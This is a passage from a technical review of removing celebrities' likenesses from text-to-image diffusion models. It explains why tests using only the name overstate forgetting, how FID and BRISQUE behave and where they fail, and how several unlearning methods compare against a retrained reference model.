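This second outcome is fairly likely when an edit starts from the name. Captions of Pitt's photos also mention his films, his roles and the people next to him, and an edit that changes how the model handles "Brad Pitt" may hardly affect those words.

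Suppose the original model generates a recognisable Pitt in 90 of 100 images when prompted with his name, and in 20 of 100 when prompted with a description of one of his film roles. After an edit, the counts are 2 and 18. Testing with the name alone would show a 98% drop in likenesses, but the drop for the description is only 10%.

### What a wider set of prompts contains

The simplest way to extend the test is to keep the name and change the scene. Pham and colleagues, for example, use "Henry Cavill jogging across a bridge at dawn" along with plain portraits. Other tests misspell the name, which was enough to defeat one of Kumari and colleagues' edits. Moon and colleagues also try translated prompts.

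A description leaves out the name. It may give a role, such as "the first Black U.S. president", or mention the person's career and appearance. Descriptions are hard to write because they can evoke somebody else. *CRCE* gives the example of describing Samuel L. Jackson as a frequent co-star of Bruce Willis, which makes Stable Diffusion draw Willis. If an edited model draws no Jackson from that prompt, this isn't evidence that the edit worked, because the unedited model didn't draw him either.

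### EMMA's test on 50 celebrities

Lu Wei, Yuta Nakashima and Noa Garcia built the *EMMA* benchmark, presented at CVPR 2026, to compare prompts that name a concept with prompts that describe it. It covers erasure, retention, computational efficiency, image quality and social bias. The full paper lists 13 metrics, though the conference abstract gives 12. All but one of the 13 apply to celebrities. The exception uses synonyms, which people's names don't have.

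For the celebrity part, Wei and colleagues picked 300 names at random from the GIPHY detector's list and dropped those that Stable Diffusion couldn't draw reliably. They chose 50 of the rest, balancing gender and ethnicity. The direct prompts for each person were the plain name and ten versions with a word attached, such as "confidentTaylorSwift". ChatGPT wrote five short and five long descriptions without the name. They generated 30 images from each prompt and checked them with the GIPHY detector.

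The table gives target accuracy for each type of prompt. Forget-Me-Not has its own baseline because it ran on a different version of Stable Diffusion.

| Model | Name | Name with attached word | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, version 1.4 | 89.7% | 75.3% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| Concept ablation | 29.0% | 32.7% | 9.3% | 10.8% |
| ESD | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
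| UCE | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| MACE | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Original, version 2.1 | 90.5% | 74.2% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 78.0% | 49.9% | 14.3% | 13.9% |

The original models rarely drew the right person from a description, so an edit that did nothing would still seem to erase the celebrity in over 90% of these images. People did much better with the descriptions. In a check on ten of the celebrities, four English speakers picked the right name from five options 93% of the time. But ChatGPT was asked to write about distinctive traits, career highlights or cultural impact, and much of that is hard to draw. The long description of the comedian Aziz Ansari, for example, includes the line "His jokes are never just jokes", which gives an image model little to draw.

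Only concept ablation and Forget-Me-Not did worse on descriptions than their original models. With short descriptions, target accuracy rose from 4.0% to 9.3% for concept ablation and from 7.1% to 14.3% for Forget-Me-Not. These two methods were also the weakest on the plain name. The edit may not fully explain concept ablation's increase, because its images used more denoising steps and about twice as much computation as the original model's. The detector also recognised other celebrities more often in its images (89.6% against 78.7%). That explanation doesn't fit Forget-Me-Not, whose images of other celebrities became less recognisable.

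MACE removed 97% of the likenesses that the name produced, but only about half of those from short descriptions and two thirds of those from long ones. This is weak evidence that MACE disabled the name rather than removing the likeness, because its target accuracy was between 2.1% and 2.7% for every type of prompt. The remaining cases may have little to do with descriptions. They could be detector errors, or a few people on whom the edit failed. A single celebrity whom the detector finds in every image adds two percentage points to an average over 50 people.

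*EMMA*'s main finding, that erased concepts return when a prompt describes them, therefore comes from categories other than celebrities. After MACE erased everyday objects, the target still appeared in 1.4% of images when the prompt used its name and 29.5% when the prompt used a long description. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern doesn't hold for celebrities.

The retention test used 15 random celebrities and five that ChatGPT judged similar to the target. ESD barely changed recognition of the random group but lowered recognition of the similar group from 82.2% to 68.6%. UCE scored 86.6% for the random group and 81.4% for the similar group, and MACE scored about 90% for both. The people ChatGPT chose don't always look like the target. For example, one of those chosen for Aziz Ansari was Jackie Chan.

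UCE took 76 seconds to remove a celebrity, MACE took 91 and ESD took almost 800. Generating an image took 2.5 seconds with the original model and 5 to 16 seconds with the edited ones. Most of the extra time comes from the published code, since every method except concept ablation needs about as much computation per image as the original.

The quality score is harder to interpret because the comparison images are photos of everyday scenes. An edited model could come closer to them by producing fewer celebrity portraits, which could explain why ESD's FID of 84.2 is much better than the original's 130.0.

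To measure gender bias, Wei and colleagues checked whether images for "a person" looked more like those for "a man" or "a woman". ESD increased the bias towards men from 0.005 to 0.012, while UCE reduced it to 0.002. Wei and colleagues also describe ESD as increasing ethnic bias, but in the celebrity results its ethnicity scores are lower than the original model's.

### Training on many prompts for each person

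If a test with one prompt is too narrow, training on one prompt may be too. Pham and colleagues' method, Diversified Unlearning (March 2026), adds varied contexts to existing removal methods. For methods that train on noise predictions, the loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c+c_{\text{target}}) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c+c_{\text{anchor}})\big\|^2$$

where $c$ is a context such as "waving" and the plus sign joins two pieces of text. The edited model learns to treat "Barack Obama waving" as the original treated "a man waving". Both prompts contain the same action, so the training concentrates on the difference between Obama and an ordinary man. ChatGPT writes the contexts, and a recognition model discards any prompt that doesn't reliably produce the target in the original model.

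UCE needs a different version because it works directly on text vectors. Pham and colleagues blend the vectors for the name with those for phrases like "a man", keeping 99.9% of the name. They also add the phrases to the preservation list.

Their main experiment removed ten celebrities together, including Margot Robbie, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. The baselines were ESD, UCE, AP, AGE and ACE. AP protects the concepts that the edit would damage most, AGE searches for a suitable anchor, and ACE is also designed to stop users from adding the target to an existing picture. A vision-language model rated how closely the images resembled each celebrity, on a scale converted to percentages. In each cell, the first number is for the baseline and the second is for its diversified version.

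| Method | Resemblance to the ten targets (lower is better) | Resemblance for 15 other celebrities (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.78 → 5.50 | 31.68 → 46.15 |
| UCE | 4.48 → 2.83 | 31.42 → 24.40 |
| AP | 13.55 → 6.10 | 14.97 → 51.15 |
| AGE | 18.84 → 12.59 | 6.98 → 12.59 |
| ACE | 29.45 → 13.53 | 76.72 → 75.05 |

Erasure improved for all five methods. Preservation improved greatly for ESD and AP but got worse for UCE and slightly worse for ACE, although Pham and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. Diversified AGE scores 12.59 in both columns, which may be a copying error. Its images of other celebrities improved much more on a CLIP-based measure of similarity to the original model's images.

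The score is based on a rating from 0 to 4. An image can get a 1, or 25%, for showing someone of the same sex or age who is almost certainly not the celebrity. An average of 12.5% could therefore mean that half the images show such a person, or that one in eight is an excellent likeness.

Removing ten people at once also did far more damage than removing one. When the only target was Henry Cavill, diversified ESD scored 0.15 for him and 85.38 for other celebrities, compared with 7.35 and 80.03 for ordinary ESD.

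Pham and colleagues divided the test prompts into eight types, from the bare name to elaborate scenes and different framings. Ordinary ESD, AP and AGE erased the ten celebrities better than their diversified versions when the prompt was the bare name, but the diversified versions did better on most of the other types. Testing with only the name would therefore have ranked the ordinary versions higher.

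However, every example celebrity prompt in the paper contains the name, so the experiment mainly shows that the edit works in more scenes. The only test with a description was for the video-game character Mario, described as a plumber with a red hat and a moustache. AP scored 38.13 and diversified AP scored 33.75, compared with 12.70 and 8.60 on the broader Mario test. Training on varied prompts that all contain the name may therefore do little against prompts that describe the person without the name.

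Pham and colleagues also distinguish methods that steer the model away from a concept from those that make the concept less likely. They suspect many name-based methods only steer. When they added noise during generation, AP's score for the ten celebrities rose to 39.63, almost three times its score in the ordinary test, while Diversified AP's score rose only to 14.94. AP had evidently left much of these people's likenesses in the model.

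An edit that also blocks descriptions may do more damage elsewhere. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen methods with prompts that imply an object without naming it, such as "a jockey at the racetrack" for a horse. After editing with SEOT, models still produced the target for 24.5% of these prompts, but the method scored 85.1 for preserving neighbouring concepts. With STEREO, which trains against attempts to get around the edit, the rate was only 3.5%, but the preservation score was 18.0. No method did well on both measures. The targets were objects and animals such as castles and dogs, and nobody has shown that the trade-off is as severe for faces.

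### Letting a language model write the test

Writing hundreds of descriptions by hand is slow, and a developer who knows how an edit works may unintentionally avoid the prompts that defeat it. *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (Yeats, Hannan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do this work. Given only the target, the language model lists misspellings, writes detailed prompts that evoke the target without naming it, and ranks related concepts that the edit may have damaged.

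The examples were characters, styles and objects, not real people. After ESD had removed Mickey Mouse, every generated prompt produced him more often than his name did, half of them by about 30 percentage points. In another test, concept ablation replaced "Formula 1 car" with an ordinary car. Prompting with the name then produced no Formula 1 cars, but the best generated prompt produced them 20% of the time. CLIP classified each image as the target or a similar concept, so the percentages are approximate.

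The language model can also write the ordinary test prompts. *TILDE* (2026) uses a language model to vary the setting, weather and activity in these prompts, whereas many earlier tests put each name into the same few templates.

Automatically generated prompts don't always make the original model draw the target, as EMMA's celebrity descriptions show. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write prompts without the target's name, then keeps only those from which the original model draws the target. An edited model therefore passes only if its response has changed. In the paper's experiments, erased celebrities mostly stayed erased under these prompts, with some exceptions for Donald Trump. This is better evidence than EMMA's high scores, and it suggests that descriptions bring back people less often than objects. One likely reason is that few phrases identify a single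 face as reliably as a name does.

### What a claim of forgetting needs

A developer who tests just the name can claim only that the name no longer produces the face. To claim more, they need to test descriptions that produced the face in the original model and report results for each person separately. Even then, if none of 150 images shows the target, the true rate for those prompts could still be about 2%, and the result doesn't cover descriptions that nobody tried.

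In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) warn that tests based on fixed references or classifiers can miss knowledge that other prompts still reach. But a detailed enough description of someone's features might produce a lookalike even from a model that had never seen that person, and a test could mistake this for remembered knowledge. Running the same descriptions on the retrained reference would show whether the edited model produces the face more often.

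Prompts also test the model only as it is now, and further training can bring back a face that seemed to be gone in these tests. Most of these results show only that a given set of prompts no longer produces the person, so "forgotten" is too strong a word for them.

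## Measuring image quality with FID and BRISQUE

Editing a model to stop it drawing the target may also make it worse at drawing everything else. To check for this, most papers on unlearning report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), and some also report BRISQUE. FID compares two large sets of images, while BRISQUE rates one image at a time. Both predate unlearning research on diffusion models. Researchers developed FID to judge image generators during training and BRISQUE to rate damaged photographs.

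### From two sets of images to one distance

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID to measure how close a generator's images come to real ones. FID runs every image through Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It uses the 2,048 numbers, called features, that the network computes just before it assigns a category. Two pictures of similar things tend to have similar features even if none of their pixels match.

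Each set of images becomes a cloud of points in 2,048 dimensions. FID keeps only two summaries of each cloud. The mean $\mu$ is its centre, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how widely the features spread and which of them rise and fall together. Heusel and colleagues then treat each cloud as a Gaussian, because this is the distribution that assumes the least beyond a given mean and covariance. The distance is

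$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

To see where the formula comes from, imagine pairing every point in the first Gaussian with a point in the second and averaging the squared distance between partners. For any pairing, this average is

$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_1)+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}(C)$$

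where $C$ is the covariance between partners. Only the last term depends on the pairing. FID uses the pairing with the smallest average, which is the one with the largest $\mathrm{Tr}(C)$. For two Gaussians, the largest possible value is $\mathrm{Tr}\big((\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$, and substituting it gives FID.

With a single feature, the matrices become ordinary variances. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in one set, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 in the other. The variances are 1 and 4, so

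$$\mathrm{FID} = (0-1)^2 + \big(1+4-2\sqrt{1\times 4}\big) = 1 + 1 = 2$$

The difference in means and the difference in spreads each contribute 1 to the total. The best pairing matches each value $x$ in the first set with $1+2x$ in the second. The gap between paired values is then $1+x$, and its square also averages 2.

FID combines image quality and variety in one number, so it can rise even when each image looks fine on its own. Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023), in *F?D*, tested the face generator StyleGAN2 with and without truncation, a setting that generally makes individual images better but less varied. Truncation raised FID from 3.1 to 21.0. The same could happen to an edited model that draws one generic man for many different names. A researcher therefore can't tell from a rise in FID alone whether quality or variety has suffered.

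The mean and covariance also don't fully describe the features. A feature that is −1 in half of the images and 1 in the other half has mean 0 and variance 1, the same as a standard bell curve, so the FID between the two would be zero. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) notes that real Inception features don't follow a Gaussian, so FID can overlook some differences between sets of images.

FID tracks obvious damage to whole images. Heusel and colleagues took 50,000 celebrity photos from CelebA and damaged them to increasing degrees with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls. They also replaced some photos with ImageNet pictures of other things. FID rose steadily in every test, while an older measure, the Inception Score, sometimes stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction.

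### Three different comparisons

Papers on unlearning use the name FID for at least three comparisons, which answer different questions.

The most common reference set for FID is COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. Moon and colleagues generated images from 30,000 COCO captions with each edited model and compared them with real COCO photos. This tests whether the model still draws ordinary things realistically. But the captions rarely name anyone, so the test gives very little evidence about whether the model still draws other celebrities recognizably.

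FID can also compare the edited model's images with the original model's images for the same captions, instead of with the photos. Moon and colleagues call this FID-SD, which measures how much the edit has changed the output. The table gives both distances for some of their methods, averaged over the concepts they removed, which include characters, artists' styles and unsafe content as well as celebrities.

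| Model | FID to real COCO photos | FID to the original model's images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.20 | 0 |
| MACE | 13.31 | 4.56 |
| Concept ablation | 13.57 | 3.20 |
| UCE | 13.78 | 3.38 |
| SLD | 16.20 | 4.48 |
| Selective Amnesia | 26.53 | 21.57 |

The last column shows that MACE changed the images more than concept ablation or UCE did, although it appears to change them least in the middle column, where its score is only 0.11 above the original model's. SLD's images moved about as far from the original model's as MACE's did, but they also moved away from real photos. The original model's images are already some distance from the photos, so an edit can change them a lot without moving them any farther away.

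Computing FID against the original model's images suits unlearning better, since the outputs for the retain set should stay the same. However, FID ignores which image belongs to which prompt. If an edit made the model draw Bill Gates for prompts naming Bill Murray, and Murray for prompts naming Gates, the set would still contain the same kinds of pictures, and FID could stay near zero.

For generators that produce only portraits, such as Arc2Face, photos of real faces are a more natural reference than photos of street scenes and kitchens. The usual collection is FFHQ, which contains 70,000 portraits from Flickr. Kabra and Balakrishnan compared all 70,000 with 50,000 images from each generator they tested.

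None of these comparisons suits prompts that name the target. An edit is supposed to change the images those prompts produce, so a larger distance from the original model's images may mean that the edit worked. For the target's prompts, Moon and colleagues therefore rate each image separately instead of using FID.

FID depends heavily on the choice of reference images and prompts. Unedited early versions of Stable Diffusion score 13.2 in Moon and colleagues' test and 14.49 in the UCE paper, but 130.0 in *EMMA*, which compares celebrity portraits with photos of everyday scenes. Xiao and colleagues, who worked with portraits of two people, report an FID above 100 even for the retrained reference model, a score that would indicate a broken model in a COCO test.

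FID also depends on the software used to compute it. Inception-v3 takes images of a fixed size, so programs usually have to shrink the pictures first, and some do this without enough smoothing, which leaves jagged edges. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) found that the resizing method alone can change which version of a model gets the best FID, and it offers a standard program, clean-fid, to avoid this. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) warns that such inconsistencies can produce vastly different scores. A difference of one or two points is therefore meaningful only if the same researchers computed both scores in the same way.

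### Why small samples give high scores

FID is biased upwards when there are few images. Suppose a feature has variance 1 and the model reproduces its distribution perfectly. Its average over $N$ generated images will still differ randomly from the true mean, and the squared error is $1/N$ on average. Squared errors can't be negative, so they add up across features instead of cancelling. If all 2,048 features had variance 1, the errors in the means alone would add about 20 points to FID with 100 images, but only 0.04 with 50,000.

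The covariance matrix is even harder to estimate because it has about 2.1 million separate entries. With 500 images, the estimated distribution has zero variance in at least 1,549 of the 2,048 dimensions.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the average score from $N$ images is approximately

$$\mathrm{FID}_N \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N}$$

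where $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ is the value for an unlimited number of images. The constant $K$ differs between models, so using the same number of images for each doesn't make the comparison fair. Suppose model A has a true FID of 10 and $K=50{,}000$, while model B has a true FID of 11 and $K=20{,}000$. With 10,000 images, A scores 15 and B scores 13, so B looks better. With 50,000 images, A scores 11 and B scores 11.4, and the order is right.

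Chong and Forsyth found a similar reversal between two separately trained copies of the same generator. *Demystifying MMD GANs* gives two more examples in which samples of equal size usually rank the models wrongly, and proves that no formula can remove the bias for every distribution. Repeating the test doesn't reveal the bias. At 50,000 images, repeated scores for the same model had a standard deviation of only about 0.05, so they looked very precise despite all having the same bias.

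Chong and Forsyth's remedy is to compute FID for several sample sizes, plot the scores against $1/N$, and extend the straight line to $1/N = 0$. Model A would score 15 with 10,000 images and 12.5 with 20,000. Reducing $1/N$ from $1/20{,}000$ to zero is the same size step as reducing it from $1/10{,}000$ to $1/20{,}000$, so it would lower the score by another 2.5 and give the true value of 10.

An edited model is derived from the original, so their $K$ values may be similar and much of the bias may cancel when their scores are compared. This is less certain if the edit reduces variety, because $K$ depends on how widely the images spread. In Moon and colleagues' table, FID to the original model's images is exactly 0 for the original model, because the images tested are identical to the reference. A second batch from the same unedited model, generated with new starting noise, would score above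 0. That score is worth reporting because an edited model tested with new noise can't be expected to do better. The score matters most in tests on one private person, which may produce only a few hundred images.

### What Inception features respond to in a portrait

ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so Inception-v3 was never trained to distinguish realistic faces from distorted ones. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, measured which parts of a portrait affect FID most. They added one image to a set of 49,999 StyleGAN2 images and calculated how sensitive FID was to each region of the added image. The most influential regions were typically outside the face and corresponded to the object class Inception-v3 predicted for the image, such as seat belt, bow tie or graduation cap.

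If FID depends so much on accessories, it should be possible to lower it without improving any faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated 250,000 portraits and, without changing the generator or any picture, selected from them to make FID as low as possible. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, a 66% drop that would normally count as a major improvement. The same distance computed with CLIP features fell by only 4%. Visible flaws were about equally common in the portraits the selection favoured and those it avoided.

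Kernel distance, which some researchers prefer for small samples, has the same problem when it uses the same features. The selection lowered it just as much.

Kabra and Balakrishnan tested how FID responds to changing one thing about a face at a time. They made 1,427 artificial portraits, then produced versions of each with a single change, such as a hat, glasses, a different skin tone or wrinkles. With Inception features, adding hats changed FID most, while wrinkles, fuller faces and frowns changed it very little. They also blurred single parts of real photographs, and found that blurring only the eyes had almost no effect on FID.

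The choice of features can even reverse a ranking. With Inception features, StyleGAN2 seemed much better than a latent diffusion model, scoring 3.1 against 10.0 (lower is better). When Kabra and Balakrishnan used features from a face recogniser, StyleGAN2 scored 17.8 and the diffusion model 6.9. Scores can only be compared within the same set of features.

An edit could slightly change the eyes and mouths of every actor in the retain set while leaving their clothes and backgrounds alone. Their friends might no longer recognise them, yet FID could stay almost the same. An unchanged FID is therefore poor evidence that the edit has preserved other people's likenesses. Identity similarity for the retained people is a much better test, and it would also be useful to apply FID's Fréchet formula to a face recogniser's features.

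FID is still worth reporting. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider it dependable for tracking one model through training and comparing settings, and they find that very high values indicate failure quite reliably. In their view, problems arise mainly when models differ a lot in architecture or training. An original model and its edited version usually have the same architecture, so a large rise in FID after an edit probably means real damage. For example, when Selective Amnesia's FID doubles to 26.5, there is little reason to attribute the rise to incidental objects such as seat belts.

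### How BRISQUE rates a single image

BRISQUE, the Blind/Referenceless Image Spatial Quality Evaluator, scores each picture separately and without a reference image, so it can help identify individual bad pictures, which FID can't. Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik (2012), in *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain*, based it on a regularity in photographs. When each pixel is adjusted for the brightness and contrast around it, the values in an undamaged photo nearly follow a bell curve. Noise, blur and compression each change the curve differently.

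BRISQUE begins with this adjustment, called local normalisation:

$$\hat I(i,j) = \frac{I(i,j)-\mu(i,j)}{\sigma(i,j)+1}$$

Here $I(i,j)$ is the brightness of one pixel, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of brightness in the 7 by 7 square around it, with more weight on pixels near the centre. If a pixel has brightness 120 and its surroundings have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 19, the normalised value is $(120 - 100)/(19 + 1) = 1$. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero in flat areas such as a clear sky.

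The next step fits a curve to all the normalised values:

$$f(x) \propto \exp\!\big(-(|x|/\beta)^{\alpha}\big)$$

The shape parameter $\alpha$ is 2 for an ordinary bell curve and 1 for a curve with a sharper peak and heavier tails. Blur pushes a photo's values towards the sharper curve, while noise makes the tails lighter. BRISQUE records $\alpha$ and the variance as two features.

BRISQUE also measures how neighbouring pixels relate, which the curve for single pixels doesn't capture. It multiplies each normalised value by that of the pixel beside it, the one below it and the two diagonal ones. The product is negative when the two values have opposite signs, so neighbours of 1 and −0.8 give −0.8. In a clean photo, the signs of neighbouring values follow a regular pattern, which distortion disturbs. For each of the four directions, BRISQUE fits a curve that can be lopsided to the products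 and records its shape, mean, left spread and right spread. That adds 16 features, for a total of 18. Repeating the process with the picture at half size gives another 18.

The last step turns these 36 numbers into a score with support vector regression, a method that learns to predict a number from examples. The examples came from LIVE, a collection of 29 photographs and 779 damaged versions of them, all with human ratings. The damage consisted of two kinds of JPEG compression, random noise, blur and simulated errors from wireless transmission.

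Mittal and colleagues trained the regression on 80% of the collection and tested it on the rest, with no photograph appearing in both parts. Across 1,000 random splits, the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.94. A rank correlation of 1 means that the score ranks the images exactly as people did. If the score ranked five images correctly except for swapping two neighbours, the correlation would be 0.9.

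BRISQUE also did well on a second collection, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but Mittal and colleagues used only four of its 17 kinds of damage, the ones also found in LIVE. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, states in its documentation that an image scored with BRISQUE must have at least one of the distortions from the training data. It gives the usual range of scores as 0 to 100, where lower is better. Xiao and colleagues' averages all lie between about 11 and 16, so their methods differ by only a small part of that range.

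### What BRISQUE misses

BRISQUE is well suited to detecting noise, blur and the blocky patterns of heavy JPEG compression, so an edit that leaves pictures grainy or smeared should raise its score.

BRISQUE doesn't measure what a picture shows. A sharp portrait of the wrong person has much the same brightness patterns as a sharp portrait of the right one, and a sixth finger has the same skin texture and kind of edges as the other five. BRISQUE also doesn't use the prompt, so a clean picture of a dog gets a good score even if the user asked for a senator. Turning a portrait upside down leaves practically all 36 features unchanged, and green skin could go undetected because the calculation uses only brightness.

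Good pictures may also get bad BRISQUE scores. Mittal and colleagues define a natural image as one that a camera captured and no computer has artificially processed, and they show that the values from an artificial picture don't follow the bell curve. Everything a diffusion model generates falls outside their definition, although a photorealistic portrait may have statistics close to a photo's. Sketches and oil paintings are more likely to be scored unfairly. If an edited model began producing photographs when prompted for sketches, its BRISQUE score might improve even though it had stopped following the prompt. Researchers can limit this problem by giving the original model the same prompts and checking that the style hasn't changed.

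The correlation of 0.94 therefore can't be assumed to hold for AI-generated images. Researchers test newer scores on collections of such images that people have rated. *ELIQ* (2026) uses three collections, AGIQA-3K, AIGCIQA2023 and AIGIQA-20K, and reports rank correlations, as Mittal and colleagues did. *MCIQA-2K* (2026) also uses AGIQA-3K, along with a smaller collection. According to *MCIQA-2K*, quality in these collections depends crucially on whether the content is plausible and the picture looks realistic, as well as on noise or blur. None of BRISQUE's 36 features measures plausibility directly. ELIQ builds on a vision-language model, which can at least take an image's content into account.

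*VCR* (2026) describes NIQE, a related score, as measuring how far an image's statistics are from those of undamaged photographs, without using human ratings. NIQE uses similar brightness features, so it should miss the same errors.

*Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (2026), which compares ways of protecting photos from deepfake software, combines BRISQUE with three measures made for faces: the share of images in which a detector finds no face, a face-quality score called SER-FQA, and the share of faces that a deepfake detector accepts as genuine. A high BRISQUE score counts as success there because the aim is to ruin the fake. The same combination would work for unlearning with the goals reversed, and it would detect ruined faces that BRISQUE alone might miss.

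### Scores for change, appeal and prompt-following

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two individual images. It runs both through a neural network, measures how much their features differ at each position in several layers, and takes a weighted sum of the differences. An unlearning researcher can give the original and edited models the same prompt and starting noise, then compare the two pictures. LPIPS would detect the swap between Bill Gates and Bill Murray that FID could miss. A low value is good for the retain set, but a high value for the target shows only that something changed, which may be just the background. LPIPS also doesn't indicate which picture is better.

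An aesthetic score is a network's estimate of how attractive people would find a single image. Moon and colleagues use one for prompts that name the target, where they can't use FID. Averaged over all four categories of concepts, the scores differed little, with the original model at 5.34 and the seven edited ones between 5.10 and 5.34. On prompts for unsafe content, SLD raised the score from 5.10 to 5.32, probably by replacing the content rather than improving the same pictures. A change in this score is therefore hard to interpret when the edit is meant to change the subject.

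The CLIP score is the simplest prompt-alignment score, a measure of how well a picture matches its text. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether it can show that a model has forgotten a target. They scored images with and without the target against prompts with and without it, and the four sets of scores overlapped heavily for both nudity and Van Gogh's style. They conclude that the CLIP score can't reliably establish forgetting. The score can still help compare how well models follow prompts on the retain set.

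Moon and colleagues use ImageReward and PickScore for this purpose, two scores trained on people's preferences between images. After MACE removed cartoon characters and other intellectual property, the edited model's FID to COCO photos was 12.99, slightly better than the original model's 13.20, but its average ImageReward fell from 0.17 to −0.01. Its pictures were as close to real photographs as before, but they matched their captions less well.

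Moon and colleagues also check whether an edited model still draws the other things in a prompt that names the target. A language model lists these things, and a vision-language model looks for each of them in the picture. For "Bill Clinton playing guitar", it would look for the guitar. Across characters, styles and celebrities, the original model included 56% of these things, and models edited with concept ablation included 60%. Moon and colleagues suspect that the original model does worse because it also has to fit the target into the picture. An edited model can therefore score higher than the original on this test without generating better images.

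The table covers both these scores and the identity tests. Its entries on whole-image damage, blurred eyes and reduced variety are based largely on experiments. Most of the others follow from how each score works.

| Failure after an edit | FID | BRISQUE | More direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur or blocky patterns across the whole image | Rises | Rises | Either score is enough |
| Blurred eyes in an otherwise sharp portrait | Hardly changes | May rise slightly | Face-quality score |
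| A sixth finger | Unlikely to change | No change | People looking at the images |
| The same generic face for many names | Rises if it affects enough images | No change | Identity similarity for each retained person |
| Another actor's name produces the wrong face | Hardly changes | No change | Identity similarity for that actor, or LPIPS |
| The model ignores part of the prompt | Changes only if the overall mix of images changes | No change | Prompt-alignment score, or a check for each object |
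| The target's name produces a picture without a face | Not measured on ordinary captions | No change if the picture is clean | Face-detection failure rate |
| The target's face still appears | No reliable change | No change | Identity similarity or target accuracy |

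## The trade-off measured against a model that never saw the person

Most experiments have no model retrained without the person to compare with, but a small fine-tuning experiment can have one. In an ICCV 2025 paper, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on two people, removed one with several methods, and compared the results with a model fine-tuned only on the other.

### The two people and the reference

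The two people come from the celebrity collection CelebA-HQ and have distinct features. Xiao and colleagues used DreamBooth to link each face to a name, so that a prompt such as "a photo of Laura" produces an image of one of them. They trained both the text encoder and the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 50 epochs (passes through the training photos), mixing in DreamBooth's usual generic images. The result is the original model in this experiment.

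The retrained reference starts from the same public version of Stable Diffusion but learns only the retained person. Training took 937.5 seconds (just under 16 minutes) on hardware with four RTX 4090 graphics cards.

This reference was fine-tuned without the removed person's photos, but Stable Diffusion's earlier training on web images may have included the same celebrity under their real name. The reference therefore shows what the model draws for "Laura" when fine-tuning hasn't linked that face to the name. It can't show how a model would behave if it had never been trained on any photos of that person.

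### Four ways to remove one of them

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, limit which weights may change. They calculate how strongly each weight affects the noise-prediction error on the target's images, let the half with the strongest effect change, and freeze the rest. Training then gives the target's prompt, $c_{\text{target}}$, the meaning of another prompt, $c'$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c') - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{target}})\big\|^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_r)\big\|^2$$

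The second term, weighted by $\beta$, is ordinary training on retained images with their own prompts, $c_r$. Xiao and colleagues used prompts such as "This is a photo of James" for $c'$. SalUn therefore resembles concept ablation and differs from it mainly in the mask.

In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) add a second objective to an existing removal method such as ESD or UCE. The procedure repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on the target's images, as a user might do to bring the target back. It then adjusts the real model so that this relearning would be slower and would damage related concepts. The second objective matters only if someone trains the model further, so testing the edited model without further training evaluates only part of what the method is meant to do.

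*Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SFRon, which trains the model to make larger errors on the target's images, then repairs the damage with ordinary training on retained ones. Images on which the error is already large count for less, which keeps the error from growing out of control. Like SalUn, SFRon uses a mask to select weights, but it selects only those that matter much more for the target's images than for the retained ones. SalUn's mask ignores the retained images, so it can select weights that both groups need.

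Xiao and colleagues' own method, Orthogonal Unlearning & Replay (OUR), changes the model's features, the numbers that one layer passes on to the next. In the first phase, training minimises

$$\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big[F_l(x;\theta)^T F_l(x;\theta_{\text{old}})\big]^2$$

where $F_l(x;\theta)$ contains the features of layer $l$ for one of the target's images, and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ are the weights before the edit. The product in brackets is zero when the new features are at right angles to the old ones. Suppose a layer has only two features and they start at $(3, 4)$. Their product with themselves is 25, so the loss is 625. If training moves them to $(4, -3)$, the product is $12 - 12 = 0$ and the loss vanishes. The features have the same length as before but no longer point in the direction that represented the target.

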